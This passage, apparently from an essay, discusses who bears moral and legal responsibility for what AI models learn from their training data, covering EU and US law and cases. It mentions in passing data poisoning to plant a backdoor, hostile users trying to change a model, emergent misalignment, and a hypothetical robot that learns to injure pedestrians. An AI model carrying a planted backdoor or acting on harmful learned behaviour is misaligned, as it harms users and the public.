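Someone who plants documents to install a backdoor knows what result she wants and acts to bring it about, so she is clearly responsible by Matthias's standard, even if she can't be sure the attack will work. Her guilt doesn't excuse a developer that took no precautions, much as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse a bank that left its vault open. Freelancers who mark their résumés also intend the effect and should answer for it, although they may have a better justification.

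Paid raters mostly follow instructions. Lechterman distinguishes the account a worker owes to whoever delegated a task from the account a wrongdoer owes for harm. A rater owes the developer careful work on the agreed terms, and if she does it, she has not wronged the people the assistant later misleads. A rater who clicks at random has cheated her employer, and might share the blame for any harm if she knew the ratings would train something dangerous, such as a medical assistant. But the developer can audit her work, and only the developer can see how her choices combine with everyone else's.

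A user who clicks thumbs-up has not agreed to train the model. She is reacting to one answer and can't know how much weight, if any, the company will give her rating. Telling her that ratings help train future models would change little. She becomes responsible only if she tries to change the model, as the hostile users in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments did.

An author who never knew that a developer would train on her work bears the least responsibility. She is still answerable to her readers for what she wrote, and to anyone she libelled, but she didn't decide to build a system that would repeat it to millions of people. The same reasoning applies to people whose past decisions become training data. A loan officer who illegally refused people because of their race should answer to those people, while the lender should answer for training a model on those refusals and applying it to new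 applicants.

These judgements can change as people learn more. An official who orders thousands of websites to carry the same wording today can foresee that models will learn it, so they have more to answer for than one who gave the same order before chatbots existed.

### Consent, credit and payment

People whose data is used to train a model may be owed something even when they aren't responsible for its behaviour. Consent matters most when the data is personal. An applicant gives a lender her details to get a loan, and may reasonably object if the lender uses them to train a model that judges other people.

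A 2019 EU copyright directive generally lets companies analyse published text without permission if they can lawfully access it and the rights holder has not reserved that use. This makes it practical to build large corpora, but gives little protection to authors who don't know how to opt out or whose text other sites have copied.

Credit is easiest to give when a chatbot searches the web, because it can list the pages it used. When a model draws on its training instead, the developer can often name the data sets but can't reliably say whose pages influenced a particular sentence.

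Paying contributors is difficult because most contributions are small. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among the 250 billion pages in Common Crawl, each page would earn 0.4 cents, and a blogger with 500 pages would get $2. Paying people according to their influence would be worse, because it would reward governments for putting the same wording on millions of pages, and the highest rate per page might go to an attacker who planted 250 documents.

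It makes more sense to pay raters for their time and authors for permission, neither of which requires measuring how their data affected the model. Payment can have little to do with influence, as a US case shows. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors' claim therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, not on what Claude had learned from them.

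### European rules on training data

The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on developers ("providers") and the organisations that use their systems ("deployers"). It imposes none on people merely because their writing or ratings ended up in a training set.

The strictest data rules cover high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, screen job applicants or decide school admissions. A developer will have to document where its data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the data was labelled and cleaned, and what it is supposed to measure. The developer must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its future input, as in predictive policing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

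These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

If such rules had applied to the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, its developer would have had to write down the assumption that medical costs measure need, and someone might have questioned it. But for most high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own compliance, and good records don't guarantee that a model has learned the right lesson. The lender could describe its 10,000 past decisions accurately and still overlook the hundred that its officers split 55 to 45.

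Deployers will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and check that any input they control is relevant and representative. Someone significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. This addresses the moral and public accountability gaps more directly than the rules on data do.

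Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. Developers must have a policy for respecting authors' copyright opt-outs and must publish a summary of their training data. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list their main data sets and the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, though small companies can give a shorter list of domains. They also state whether they used their users' data or text generated by other models.

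The summary can help a publisher discover that a developer used its site, but it won't show how much the site influenced the model. A list of domains can also miss text that has spread to other sites, as official Chinese wording has.

### Liability for products that keep learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Two passages address the problem Matthias raised almost directly. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

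Suppose Matthias's vehicle were a delivery robot in a European city that learned to cut across pavements and injured a pedestrian. She would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. If technical complexity still made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the defect or the causal link once she had shown that it was likely.

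A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect results from software or updates under its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer could have tried that argument about emergent misalignment before researchers reported it, but would struggle to make it now.

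Companies that supply components, such as a pretrained model, can be liable too. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so authors aren't liable in this way. If an attacker's poisoned data combines with a defect to cause an injury, the attacker's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

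The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. It would therefore help the pedestrian, but not the lender's rejected applicants or the women and minority candidates at St George's.

### Discrimination and deletion in the United States

In the US, discrimination law may apply to a company that supplies hiring software as well as the employer that uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly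 delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to discriminate. For the age claim, he must show that a specific practice put older applicants at a disadvantage. Workday could then defend itself by proving that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age. For the race claim, the defence is that the practice was related to the job and necessary for the business. Showing that a model had accurately copied an employer's past choices would probably satisfy neither test, since those choices might themselves have been discriminatory.

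US regulators have also made companies delete models because of how the companies obtained the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo-storage company Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' data. It also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. A similar settlement in 2022 covered a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

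In such cases the FTC alleges that a company obtained or kept data improperly. It doesn't have to show that the model behaved badly or measure how much the data changed it. This makes consent easier to enforce, because it is much simpler to prove that a data set was used to train a model than to trace its effect on the model's behaviour. However, both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that resisted.

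Deleting a large language model could also be a disproportionate penalty, since its training data might mix a few thousand improperly obtained records with billions of web pages. A developer that tracks which data went into each model can at least show which of its models never used those records.
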